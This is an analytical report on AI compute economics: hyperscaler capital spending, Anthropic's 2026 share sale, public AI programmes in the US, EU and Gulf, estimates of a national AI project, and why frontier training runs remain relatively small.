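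Accounting makes these profits look somewhat better than they are. Alphabet spreads the cost of its servers over six years. About 65 per cent of its spending on technical infrastructure goes on servers and networks, or roughly $130 billion in 2026. That is $22 billion a year when spread over six years, but would be $33 billion a year over four. The $11 billion difference is about a quarter of what Google Cloud now earns in a year. Amazon has already cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of development in AI.

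The value of a backlog also depends on whether customers can pay. Amazon's future orders include about two gigawatts of its own Trainium chips for OpenAI and up to five for Anthropic, and both developers depend on investors to fund their growth. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon had $53.4 billion of pre-tax income mainly from its own investments in Anthropic, according to Amazon (2026). Its net income that quarter was $62.6 billion. Gains on shares that Amazon keeps provide no cash for chips, and a fall in AI valuations would hurt both its reported profit and a major customer.

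The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". When one company invests in a project, supplies it and buys its services, outsiders struggle to tell who would bear a loss. Lower-rated AI borrowers are already paying more interest relative to safe bonds, and the Bank worries that stress in one part of the system could spread to others. But it finds that recent market falls did little damage elsewhere.

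S&P expects its six companies to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only in 2029, according to a report by the Chinese news outlet 界面新闻, *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026). According to Saxena's *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (2026), Arete Research, a London firm that studies technology shares, calculates that capex will take nearly all of the largest cloud companies' operating cash flow in 2026. The firm also projects a $600 billion gap as these companies commit more money.

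These warnings are compatible with the order books, because customers can want all the compute on offer while the companies still need two or three years of outside money to supply it. Supplying it therefore depends on whether investors will wait. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 per cent on the day after its October results, wiping out $500 billion of market value, mainly because advertising on its search engine had grown more slowly than analysts expected. Alphabet did not cut its capex forecast. A weaker search business would be a more serious problem than a one-day fall in its share price, since advertising supplies much of the cash that makes Alphabet such a safe borrower.

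Financing does not appear to limit the four largest companies' spending in 2026. They still have profitable older businesses, and Amazon at least could balance its books fairly quickly if it stopped increasing its capex. Oracle and the specialist cloud firms have less financial room. CoreWeave invested $21.5 billion in 2025, and its suppliers financed a growing part of that by letting it pay later. If lenders become nervous, these firms will probably have to cut back first.

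### Anthropic's share sale

AI developers have no large older business to pay for their compute, so their fundraising shows more directly how much investors will finance. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, selling 980 million shares at $83 each. It raised about $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares rose 17 per cent on the first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion.

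At that price Anthropic had about 18 billion shares, so it raised the money by selling little more than 5 per cent of itself. The money would buy two one-gigawatt data centres. It is also about two thirds of what the United States would spend in a year on a project that took the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project did at its peak. Anthropic's annualised revenue had been below $9 billion only a year earlier, so investors were paying for the growth they expect.

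Shares suit short-lived equipment better than loans do, because a company doesn't have to repay shareholders by a set date. But five gigawatts of capacity, the most that Anthropic has reserved from Amazon, would cost about $200 billion to build at $40 billion per gigawatt, and the $81 billion from the share sale is less than half of that. Anthropic pays for the capacity as it uses it rather than buying it outright, but the money from the share sale also has to cover salaries and the cost of serving customers.

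Anthropic could raise a similar sum again by selling another 5 per cent, if its share price holds. Terrats described in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026) how the price fell below $83 within a week. By 4 December it was about 45 per cent above that level. A developer that can choose when to sell shares may do very well in such a market, but one that must sell in a bad month to pay for chips it has already ordered could raise far less.

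## What do governments spend on AI compute, and what could a national project add?

In July 2026 the White House announced more than $5 billion for the Genesis Mission, a programme that applies AI to scientific research. Together, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spend that much on capex in a little over two days. The mission's director, Darío Gil, had told Congress he envisioned it as "our generation's Manhattan or Apollo scale project", according to Nextgov's *AI, quantum computing, fusion energy remain Energy’s top research priorities* (2025). A project that took the same share of American GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at its peak would cost about $126 billion a year.

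### American public money

Only part of the $5 billion is for compute. More than 15 agencies are contributing research awards, datasets and facilities, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Dahlkamp (2026), in *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research*, describes a wider push to steer federal science funding toward AI, so agencies would probably have spent some of this money on other research without the mission. The Department of Energy, which runs the mission, has announced awards of about $320 million and $293 million, which pay for research teams as well as computing. Its leaders have not said what they expect the whole mission to cost, FedScoop reports.

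The clearest request for compute is $1.2 billion for the 2027 financial year, in the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum*. It would support three AI supercomputers (Lux, Equinox and Solstice) and some work on quantum computers, according to Zhang's *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (2026). At $40 billion per gigawatt, $1.2 billion would buy about 30 megawatts of data centre, a tenth of the power the largest AI supercomputer needed in March 2025.

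The department therefore relies on companies for much of its hardware. It plans to build Solstice, with 100,000 Nvidia chips, in partnership with Nvidia and Oracle. In October 2026, 11 companies pledged $2.4 billion of AI tools and compute credits to the mission (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Nvidia promised $1 billion of this, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. The pledges are twice as large as the department's request for supercomputers. But a credit probably costs a company less to provide than its face value, and some credits are spread over several years, such as the $40 million over three years in Microsoft's earlier $60 million pledge (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*).

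### Europe's gigafactories

The European Union has a bigger plan but has firmly committed little money to it. In July 2026 it invited bids to build up to seven "gigafactories", AI data centres with a combined cost of about €30 billion ($34 billion). The EU and its member states would provide about €10 billion and private investors the rest, according to Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that the EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion so far, which it expects member states to match. Any further EU money depends on its next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

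Public money for the EU's AI gigafactories will mostly buy computing time. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) says that the EU's supercomputing body and several member states will jointly buy access, while private consortia build and operate the sites. In November EuroHPC extended the bidding timetable, and the last deadline is now in February 2027.

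Four of the sites would have at least 75,000 advanced chips each, and another three would have at least 100,000 each. Together they would have at least 600,000 chips, for less than the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre. A developer that wanted to use all of them for one training run would also need agreements with the operators of every site.

### Gulf state funds

Gulf governments invest mainly through state-owned funds, which buy shares and expect a return. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, was one of the four initial investors in Stargate, the data-centre programme that OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025. Later that year, MGX joined a group that agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers, an American operator, for about $40 billion. That deal changed the ownership of existing sites but did not itself add any chips.

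Other Gulf plans would create new capacity. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, which has assets of about $900 billion, owns Humain, a company founded in 2025 to build data centres and develop AI. Also in 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. At $40 billion per gigawatt, the campus would cost about $200 billion, but the first phase is only one gigawatt. Pilz and colleagues found that most government-backed projects outside the United States and China were small compared with the leading American systems. They added that the American government could block the supply of chips if it saw a project as a threat to its lead.

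| Programme | Headline size | Type of money | Firm so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission, federal agencies | Over $5 billion | Research awards, data, facilities and compute | At least $610 million of awards |
| US Energy Department's AI supercomputers | $1.2 billion | Budget request for 2027 | Nothing in the House committee's bill |
| Genesis Mission, companies | $2.4 billion | AI tools and compute credits | Pledges |
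| EU gigafactories | €30 billion | One third public, two thirds private | About €1 billion from the EU |
| Purchase of Aligned Data Centers | About $40 billion | State and private investment in an existing company | Agreed in 2025 |
| Abu Dhabi campus | 5 gigawatts | Announced construction | First phase of 1 gigawatt |

The sums in the table should not be added together, because they may count the same money twice. When a Gulf fund buys shares in an American AI developer, for example, the money may appear again as a data-centre company's capital spending. Such investment increases the amount companies can finance, but the companies still control the chips.

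### How companies overtook public laboratories

In 2019, a government owned the world's leading AI supercomputer. Summit, at the Energy Department's Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee, had nearly 28,000 AI chips and cost about $200 million, according to Pilz and colleagues. Its successor, Frontier, led in 2022 and 2023. By March 2025 the leader was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, with 200,000 chips costing about $7 billion. The most expensive government systems, Frontier and El Capitan, cost $600 million each.

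Public bodies' share of the computing power in the dataset fell from about 60 per cent in 2019 to 15 per cent in 2025. The performance of the leading public systems grew 1.9-fold a year, while the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold, so the gap widened by a factor of eight over six years. The dataset probably overstates the public share, because governments publish more about their systems than companies do.

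Governments build a few large computing systems for scientific research, whereas a company may build dozens to train models and serve millions of customers. Revenue from those customers helps pay for the company's next system, but a public laboratory has to ask for a new appropriation.

Many of the newest projects are hard to classify as public or private. Pilz and colleagues count a company's system as mixed if a government supplied more than a quarter of the funding. The European gigafactories would count as mixed if the full €10 billion of public money arrived and counted as funding. If they received only the €1 billion that is firmly committed and an equal sum from member states, public money would be 7 per cent of the total and the sites would count as private.

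Governments and researchers can also use machines they don't own by renting them from cloud companies. Academic groups can rarely afford to rent more than a few thousand chips, even briefly. A government could rent far more, so its small share of ownership does not by itself limit the size of a public training run.

### Epoch AI's estimate of a national project

A national project is a programme in which a government pools a country's AI compute and directs its use. In July 2025, Epoch AI estimated how large a training run such a project could carry out in the United States by the end of 2027. It assumed political support and ample money, so its estimate mainly reflects physical limits. Spending would match NASA's peak share of GDP, equivalent to $244 billion a year, or $732 billion over three years. That total covers the whole project, including acquisition costs, rather than a single training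 run.

The calculation assumes that 80 per cent of the money buys hardware, and that a dollar buys 30 per cent more computing speed each year:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion ≈ $779 billion of hardware at first-year prices.

The starting point for prices is the H100, the Nvidia chip behind many of the large AI systems of 2024. A dollar spent on H100s buys 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP per second, so the project's chips could perform about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP per second in total. A training run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds. Chips in a real run reach only about 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, but they work twice as fast if the run uses less precise, 8-bit numbers:

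1.7 × 10^22 × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP.

That is nearly 6,000 times the compute of GPT-4, though Epoch AI puts it at about 10,000 times. If the equipment lasts four years, the amortised cost of the run is about $50 billion.

Epoch AI made a second estimate from sales trends. It projected how many chips Nvidia would sell to American buyers and assumed that the government would pool nearly all of them. This gave the equivalent of 27 million H100s, enough for a training run of about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. With the same 40 per cent utilisation and 8-bit numbers, however, 27 million H100s produce only about 1.8 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. That is close to Epoch AI's headline result of 2 × 10^29, so the 3 × 10^29 figure may rest on an unstated assumption.

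### Would there be enough electricity?

Epoch AI calculates that the 27 million chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, slightly more than the capacity of the world's largest nuclear plant. Its inputs roughly reproduce this figure. A server with eight H100s needs 10.2 kilowatts, so 27 million chips need 34 gigawatts, and cooling and other overheads raise that to 38. But the project would mostly buy newer chips, and chips do 40 per cent more work per watt each year. If purchases follow the pattern in the first estimate, these gains halve the requirement to about 19 gigawatts. Multiplying by 40 per cent utilisation then gives 7.6.

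The last step looks like a mistake, because a chip's power use does not fall in proportion to its utilisation, the share of its theoretical arithmetic speed that a training run achieves. A chip still draws a good deal of electricity while it waits for data from memory or other chips. Pilz and colleagues leave utilisation out of their formula for peak power. Where they had both figures for a supercomputer, peak power was on average 1.5 times the average power during a benchmark test. Applying that ratio to the national project gives an average of about 13 gigawatts, with a peak of 19. The ratio is only a rough guide, because the benchmark was not an AI training run.

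Construction costs also point to a higher figure. At $40 billion per gigawatt, $732 billion would buy about 18 gigawatts of data centres.

The correction weakens Epoch AI's conclusion that power would not hold the project back. Epoch AI had identified 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity due in 2027, enough for 7.4 gigawatts but not for 13 or 19. Power stations above three gigawatts have typically taken about five years to build. The project could spread the run over many sites, as some developers already do, but a single site of the necessary size does not look feasible by the end of 2027.

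### What has changed by 2026

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to invest $720–740 billion in 2026, about as much as the national project would have spent in three years. Adding Oracle and subtracting rough estimates of non-AI spending and spending abroad leaves about $480 billion of AI investment in the United States, twice the project's $244 billion a year.

New public money would therefore add much less than it would have in 2025. If the government spent $244 billion a year on top of the roughly $640 billion that the five companies invest in AI worldwide, total investment would rise by 38 per cent. If compute in the largest run rose by the same proportion, the increase would equal about three months of growth at the recent rate of four- to fivefold a year. This assumes that factories and power companies could supply everything the government ordered. If they could not, much of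 the money would raise prices or take chips away from companies.

Pooling offers a larger gain. Epoch AI estimates that bringing American AI compute under one organisation would make the largest training run four to five times bigger, even if the project used the same fraction of its compute for that run as the leading developer does now. If so, the leading developer controls a fifth to a quarter of the country's AI compute. Pooling would allow a run of that size about a year earlier, but the gain could not be repeated the following year because the compute would already be pooled.

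A government might be able to pool existing chips without buying them. Epoch AI's estimate of the running and replacement costs of a one-gigawatt site comes to $2.3 billion for 100 days, so using 19 gigawatts for that long would cost roughly $44 billion. That is about a third of what the United States would spend in a year on a project that took the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project at its peak. The actual cost would be higher because the owners would want a profit and their customers would lose services they had already paid for. Still, money seems a smaller obstacle to pooling than the contracts and commercial rivalry that now keep the chips apart. A government could also use priority orders or guarantees, which might matter more than its budget.

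Starting late also reduces the benefit. Epoch AI compared its project with an earlier forecast in which ordinary growth would allow a run of 3 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of the decade. A three-year programme of new purchases that began now would finish at about the same time. The project would also need smaller test runs before the large one, which Epoch AI acknowledges take time however many chips are available. A war over Taiwan might persuade politicians to start a project, but it would probably also cut off much of the chip supply.

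### The argument over an AI Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for artificial general intelligence (AGI) its top recommendation. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would take over the leading AI research by 2026–28, arguing that it could not leave such a powerful technology to start-ups.

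There is a reasonable case for this prediction. Making a nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which are expensive to produce and relatively easy for a state to guard. The most capable AI models also require huge numbers of scarce chips. If a rival could steal a finished model and use it at once, the government would have strong reasons to control the data centres as well as the research.

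But most technologies with military uses have not led to anything like the Manhattan Project. Armies depend on electricity, steel and computers, and governments mostly buy these from private industry while keeping the final military applications secret. A model might be more like electricity than a bomb, because a military would have to combine it with its own data and equipment. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how dangerous a model is on its own.

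Events in 2026 support parts of both arguments. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a preview of Anthropic's most advanced model that independently found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. Such capabilities reportedly led to the American licensing order of June 2026. The government was willing to intervene, as Aschenbrenner had expected, but it used an export rule and did not buy chips or take over a laboratory. If licences can give the state most of the control it wants, a national project becomes less likely.

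Some supporters want a national project because it could pay for research that no company would fund. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) proposes that the government train models far more powerful than would be profitable, in secure data centres cut off from the internet. Researchers could then discover dangerous capabilities years before commercial models had them. The essay compares an upper estimate of $200 million for GPT-4 with the Manhattan Project's $24 billion in present-day money, which it calls "pocket change" for the American government.

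By 2026, $24 billion would not pay for a one-gigawatt data centre, but it would still rent about ten gigawatts of compute for a single 100-day run. A typical training programme now costs far less, in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The argument is therefore stronger for a government that rents compute than for one that builds data centres. It also gives the best reason to think that a state could raise the ceiling, since a state might pay for a run with no prospect of revenue. But the closer companies come to training the largest models technically possible, the less a public project could learn ahead of them.

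Opponents of a national project worry about secrecy and concentrated power. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) argue that secret, centralised development would damage public trust and provoke a militarised race with China. They also reject the idea that AGI would be a single decisive weapon. They expect national strength to come from using AI throughout the economy, so inventing the best model is not enough. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) likewise argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

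Chessen and Martell want a public programme modelled on Apollo. At Apollo's share of GDP, it would cost about $100 billion a year, which they would spend on education, energy, data, safety research and alternative approaches to AI. Such a programme could cost as much as the Manhattan Project without producing a larger training run.

Their claim that China might win a centralised race is less convincing. China can build power stations quickly, as they point out, but they also accept that export controls give the United States a clear advantage in compute. Pooling existing chips would use that advantage immediately. The objection is stronger against a long programme of new construction, where electricity would matter more.

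### Deficits and legislatures

The American government could borrow $244 billion. Its deficit in the 2025 financial year was about $1.8 trillion, or 6 per cent of GDP, and the project would increase a deficit of that size by roughly 14 per cent. But the government already pays almost $1 trillion a year in net interest, and opponents could fairly ask why it should borrow more for an industry that is raising record sums from investors.

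Congress has been cautious even about much smaller amounts. The administration wanted to take the $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers from money that Congress had set aside for hydrogen projects, while cutting the Energy Department's Office of Science by $1.1 billion. The House Appropriations Committee's bill would not fund the new AI and quantum office or make the proposed $4.7 billion transfer from the infrastructure law, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *House Appropriations Committee Passes FY2027 Dept of Energy Funding Bill*. It would instead give the Office of Science $125 million more than in 2026, partly to increase support for AI and high-performance computing. A national project at $244 billion a year would cost almost 2,000 times that increase.

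The committee expressed support for the Genesis Mission but asked for more detail on costs and infrastructure, AGU (2026) reports. Its objection to the new office may have had more to do with the department's structure than with AI, since it turned down several other proposed offices at the same time. A crisis could make Congress much more generous, but the increase needed for a national project would be hard to fit into an ordinary budget. The committee recommended about $62.5 billion for all energy and water programmes, including the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development*. Even a project at the Manhattan Project's share of GDP would cost twice that amount.

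In Europe the main difficulty is getting governments to agree. Eighteen member states have signed up to buy computing time from the gigafactories together, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*, but the next long-term EU budget needs the consent of all 27. AI funding will have to compete with farm subsidies, defence and support for poorer regions. A few large countries could go ahead on their own, though several of them already have high debts and EU rules limit their deficits.

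Gulf rulers can commit money without an elected legislature's approval, but they can spend less than the size of their sovereign wealth funds suggests. Spending the equivalent of 1 per cent of American GDP in a single year would take more than a third of the Saudi fund's assets, many of which are stakes in domestic companies that it could not sell quickly. Gulf rulers would also need American permission to buy the best chips.

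## How much of the money can reach a single training run?

If one developer had controlled every AI chip operating in the world at the end of 2025, it could have completed a training run of about 5.5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, under a five-hundredth of that. Part of the gap exists because many companies share the world's chips, but more of it exists because the developer uses most of its own compute for other work.

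### From world investment to one developer

The industry's capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, but most of the chips it buys do not go to the developers of the best-known models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30 per cent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Google's and Meta's AI laboratories used perhaps another 15 per cent. The rest went to smaller developers, to models for images or biology, and to the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

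These estimates count compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, and roughly 16 million were running if installation takes three months. If it takes six months, 12 million were running and the three developers' share was larger. Google's figures are even less certain because it also rents chips to customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts its laboratory DeepMind at between 1 million and 2.5 million.

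The table shows the largest run that each owner or user could have completed in 100 days, assuming the chips used 16-bit numbers and ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed. Using 8-bit numbers would roughly double the results.

| Compute in use at the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Largest 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Whole world | about 16 million | 5.5 × 10^28 FLOP |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | fewer than 4 million | 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP |
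| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 6 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP |
| A run of 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 10^26 FLOP |

The same steps are harder to follow in dollars, because OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute. OpenAI expects to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of the year, more than half of it in the third quarter, according to the research firm Sacra. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* found that the company's spending is growing fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023.

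If Anthropic spends at least as much in the last quarter as in the third, the two developers will pay nearly $80 billion for compute in 2026. That is 8 per cent of $1 trillion, but their share of the chips is larger, because rent covers only a year's use of equipment, while capex covers the full price at the start. Much of the equipment bought in 2026 also will not be running until 2027.

### What Anthropic does with its compute

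Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Most of it went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*), so research and development took at least $4.5 billion. That sum includes the final training runs, but also experiments, failed attempts, and the work of AI agents that write and test code.

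Anthropic has not published the share of its compute that goes to final runs. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they divide their compute, and the company has released a few figures of its own. For one week in July, AI-driven research took about 12 per cent of its research compute and safety work about 6 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Those categories may overlap with others, and one week is weak evidence about a whole year, so the size of the final runs is a better guide to their share.

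### A run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $90 million

Epoch AI's estimate of a national project assumed that a dollar spent on AI hardware in 2025 buys a peak speed of 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP per second. Four years last about 126 million seconds. At 40 per cent utilisation, one dollar of hardware therefore produces over its life

2.2 × 10^10 × 0.4 × 126 million ≈ 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP.

The amortised hardware cost of a 10^26 FLOP run is 10^26 / (1.1 × 10^18) ≈ $90 million. To finish in 100 days, the run needs about 29,000 H100s, which cost $1.3 billion to buy.

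Rental costs give a similar figure. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, while its fleet grew from 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If the fleet grew at a constant percentage rate, it averaged about 900,000, so each H100-equivalent cost roughly $18,000 for the year, or $2 an hour. At that price, the 7,900 H100-years needed for the run would have cost $140 million.

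*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the first good evidence of how large recent runs are. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP. "In many cases they used considerably less," he writes in a passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). He adds that outside estimates had usually been too high. The 10^26 figure includes post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and act as an assistant.

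A typical Claude run cost under $90 million in hardware, or about 2 per cent of what Anthropic spent on research compute in half a year. Ten such runs, or one run ten times as large, would have taken only a fifth of that spending. Anthropic had at least a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which together could have done 10^26 FLOP in under three days.

Kaplan's statement covers only most models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that the most capable ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. Other developers may also need larger runs. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors but cannot see their figures, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

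Even so, the statement indicates that the past growth trend in training compute no longer shows what a competitive model has to cost. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023. If the largest runs had grown four- to fivefold a year since then, they would have reached 4–8 × 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026 and would cost $3–8 billion in hardware at 2025 prices. Someone may have trained a model of that size, but a developer can evidently stay at or near the frontier with runs forty times smaller.

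### Why developers don't spend more on one run

Better algorithms have often improved models more than a bigger run would. Kaplan compares models by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before post-training. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, o1 and o3) have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capabilities index. The gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward successful attempts. GPT-4.5 reached a lower loss of 0.876 but scored 137, below o1 and o3.

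The comparison shows that adding more compute to pretraining was a poor use of money in at least one case. It does not show that compute stopped mattering, because reinforcement learning uses compute too. The comparison also gives developers a reason to wait. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result threefold in a year, a developer that spends $3 billion on a run today could get the same model next year for $1 billion, even if chips did not become cheaper. The main reason not to wait is that a rival might get there first.

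Finding those methods takes compute as well. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

progress in software ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Researchers need chips to find out which of their ideas work. If a final training run takes half of a developer's research compute for 100 days, its other research proceeds at 0.5^0.45, or 73 per cent, of its former speed during that time. A run that takes 2 per cent slows the other research by only 1 per cent. The exponent is a guess, but under any similar formula, giving up the last few large experiments slows research only slightly, while giving up half of all experiments slows it substantially.

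AI agents strengthen this effect. If they supply more research labour, there are more ideas to test, which makes each chip used for experiments more valuable. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would then want to increase its research compute in proportion, and attributes much of the company's recent acceleration to that increase. Such a developer might keep its final runs small for years while its total spending grows very quickly.

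Serving customers competes with training for the same chips. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and spent less than $3 billion on the compute that served customers. That is more than $5 of revenue for each dollar of that compute. The true ratio is probably lower, because cloud companies also serve Claude on their own machines. Epoch AI roughly estimates that counting those machines would raise Anthropic's total compute by a quarter, which would lower the ratio to about $3 per dollar.

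If each dollar of compute could otherwise earn $3 from paying customers, a $90 million training run would displace $270 million of sales, and a $5 billion run would displace $15 billion. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year while the number the world can serve is growing three- to fourfold, so the choice between training and sales is a real one. But Anthropic gives more compute to research than to customers, so lost sales alone can't explain why its final training runs are small.

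The last reason is that a run can fail. Faulty hardware or unstable training can make it break down, or it can finish and produce a disappointing model. A developer that has never trained at a given size doesn't know which of its settings will still work at that size. In a 2025 article on longer lead times, Epoch AI argues that investors will therefore scale up about tenfold at a time and look at the returns before paying for the next step.

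Scaling up in steps adds little to the total cost and limits the loss if the idea is bad. Suppose a run today costs $100 million and a developer wants one a thousand times larger. Going straight to that run would cost $100 billion. Doing runs of $1 billion and $10 billion first would bring the total to $111 billion, only 11 per cent more, and the developer would lose just $1 billion if the first step showed that the idea was bad. The main drawback is delay, because each step has to finish and reach customers before the developer learns much from it.

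Developers may also hold back for reasons unrelated to profit. In late November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks because of concerns about AI systems improving themselves, Faisal reports. The company had just raised $81 billion in a share sale, so a lack of money is unlikely to have been the cause.

### Chips, memory, power and building time

A developer that wanted a far larger run would have to wait for the equipment. Epoch AI's article estimates how the wait grows with a developer's total investment in compute.

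| Investment in compute | What the developer has to obtain | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | About 0 |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Its own chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade of a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new cutting-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

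Each tenfold increase adds about a year. This is only a rough rule: xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, while a typical project of that size takes up to two years. Meta's Hyperion, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, was due to take four or five years.

Chip factories have the longest lead times. Expanding an existing factory takes about two years, including 12 to 18 months for the lithography machines and other equipment to arrive. A new factory in the United States has taken around two and a half years to build, and permits can add several more years. According to Downing, Anthropic's share-sale filing lists contracts for AI chips worth about $800 billion. That is well above the level at which suppliers need new factories.

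Chip output can still grow quickly in the meantime. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, produced one to two million H100s in 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's AI chips, with the combined computing power of two million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. That was double the computing power of the previous quarter. The number of chips rose by 65 per cent, and the rest of the increase came from better designs. Across all makers, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

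Memory is a separate limit that Epoch AI's table leaves out. An AI processor needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory mounted beside it, or it spends most of its time waiting for data. Newer processors carry several times as much of this memory as the H100. Nearly all of it comes from three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Memory factories are separate from processor factories and also take years to build, so extra capacity at TSMC helps little unless the memory makers expand at the same time.

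Power plants of 100 to 1,000 megawatts have historically taken two to six years to build in the United States. Developers can partly avoid the wait by buying into projects that other companies started earlier. Anthropic's build-out uses five sites from several developers, with a combined capacity of 1.43 gigawatts and $15.2 billion in construction loans. According to Epoch AI's study of that financing, a site with permits and a large grid connection is very different from an empty plot of land. Anthropic gets its capacity sooner by using several such sites, but none has more than 430 megawatts.

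The loans for Anthropic's chips show how much the pace of spending depends on equipment deliveries. Lenders release the $34.5 billion in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, and only about $24 billion should be paid out by summer 2027. The other $10 billion is available, but the equipment it will pay for won't have arrived by then.

### What extra money buys when supply is tight

A developer in a hurry can outbid others for compute, but each dollar buys less when prices rise. The price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI. If a developer raised its compute budget by 70 per cent, the rate at which the hyperscalers had been increasing their capex, and had to pay the higher price for everything, it would get 1.31 times as much compute (1.7 / 1.3). Had prices followed the usual improvement in chips, with each dollar buying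 30 per cent more, it would have got 2.2 times as much.

Most developers pay the higher price for only some of their compute, because they signed long contracts earlier. Anthropic, however, grew so fast that it needed a lot of compute at short notice. It earned $1.72 of revenue for each dollar of compute in the third quarter, down from $2.08 in the second (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). The company attributed the fall mainly to $5 billion of higher-cost short-term compute.

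At the second quarter's ratio of compute spending to revenue, Anthropic would have spent $8.2 billion on compute in the third quarter instead of $9.9 billion. If higher prices caused the whole $1.7 billion difference, Anthropic paid $5 billion for compute that would normally cost $3.3 billion, a premium of about 50 per cent. The actual premium was probably lower, because Anthropic may also have used more compute for research.

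A second estimate comes from the data centres that Anthropic rents from xAI. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1, which has the equivalent of 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. The two sites together had the equivalent of 550,000 H100s at the end of 2025. If Anthropic rents that many, it pays up to $27,000 a year for each, also about 50 per cent more than the $18,000 that OpenAI paid on average in 2025. The premium would be smaller if Anthropic also uses chips that xAI has added since.

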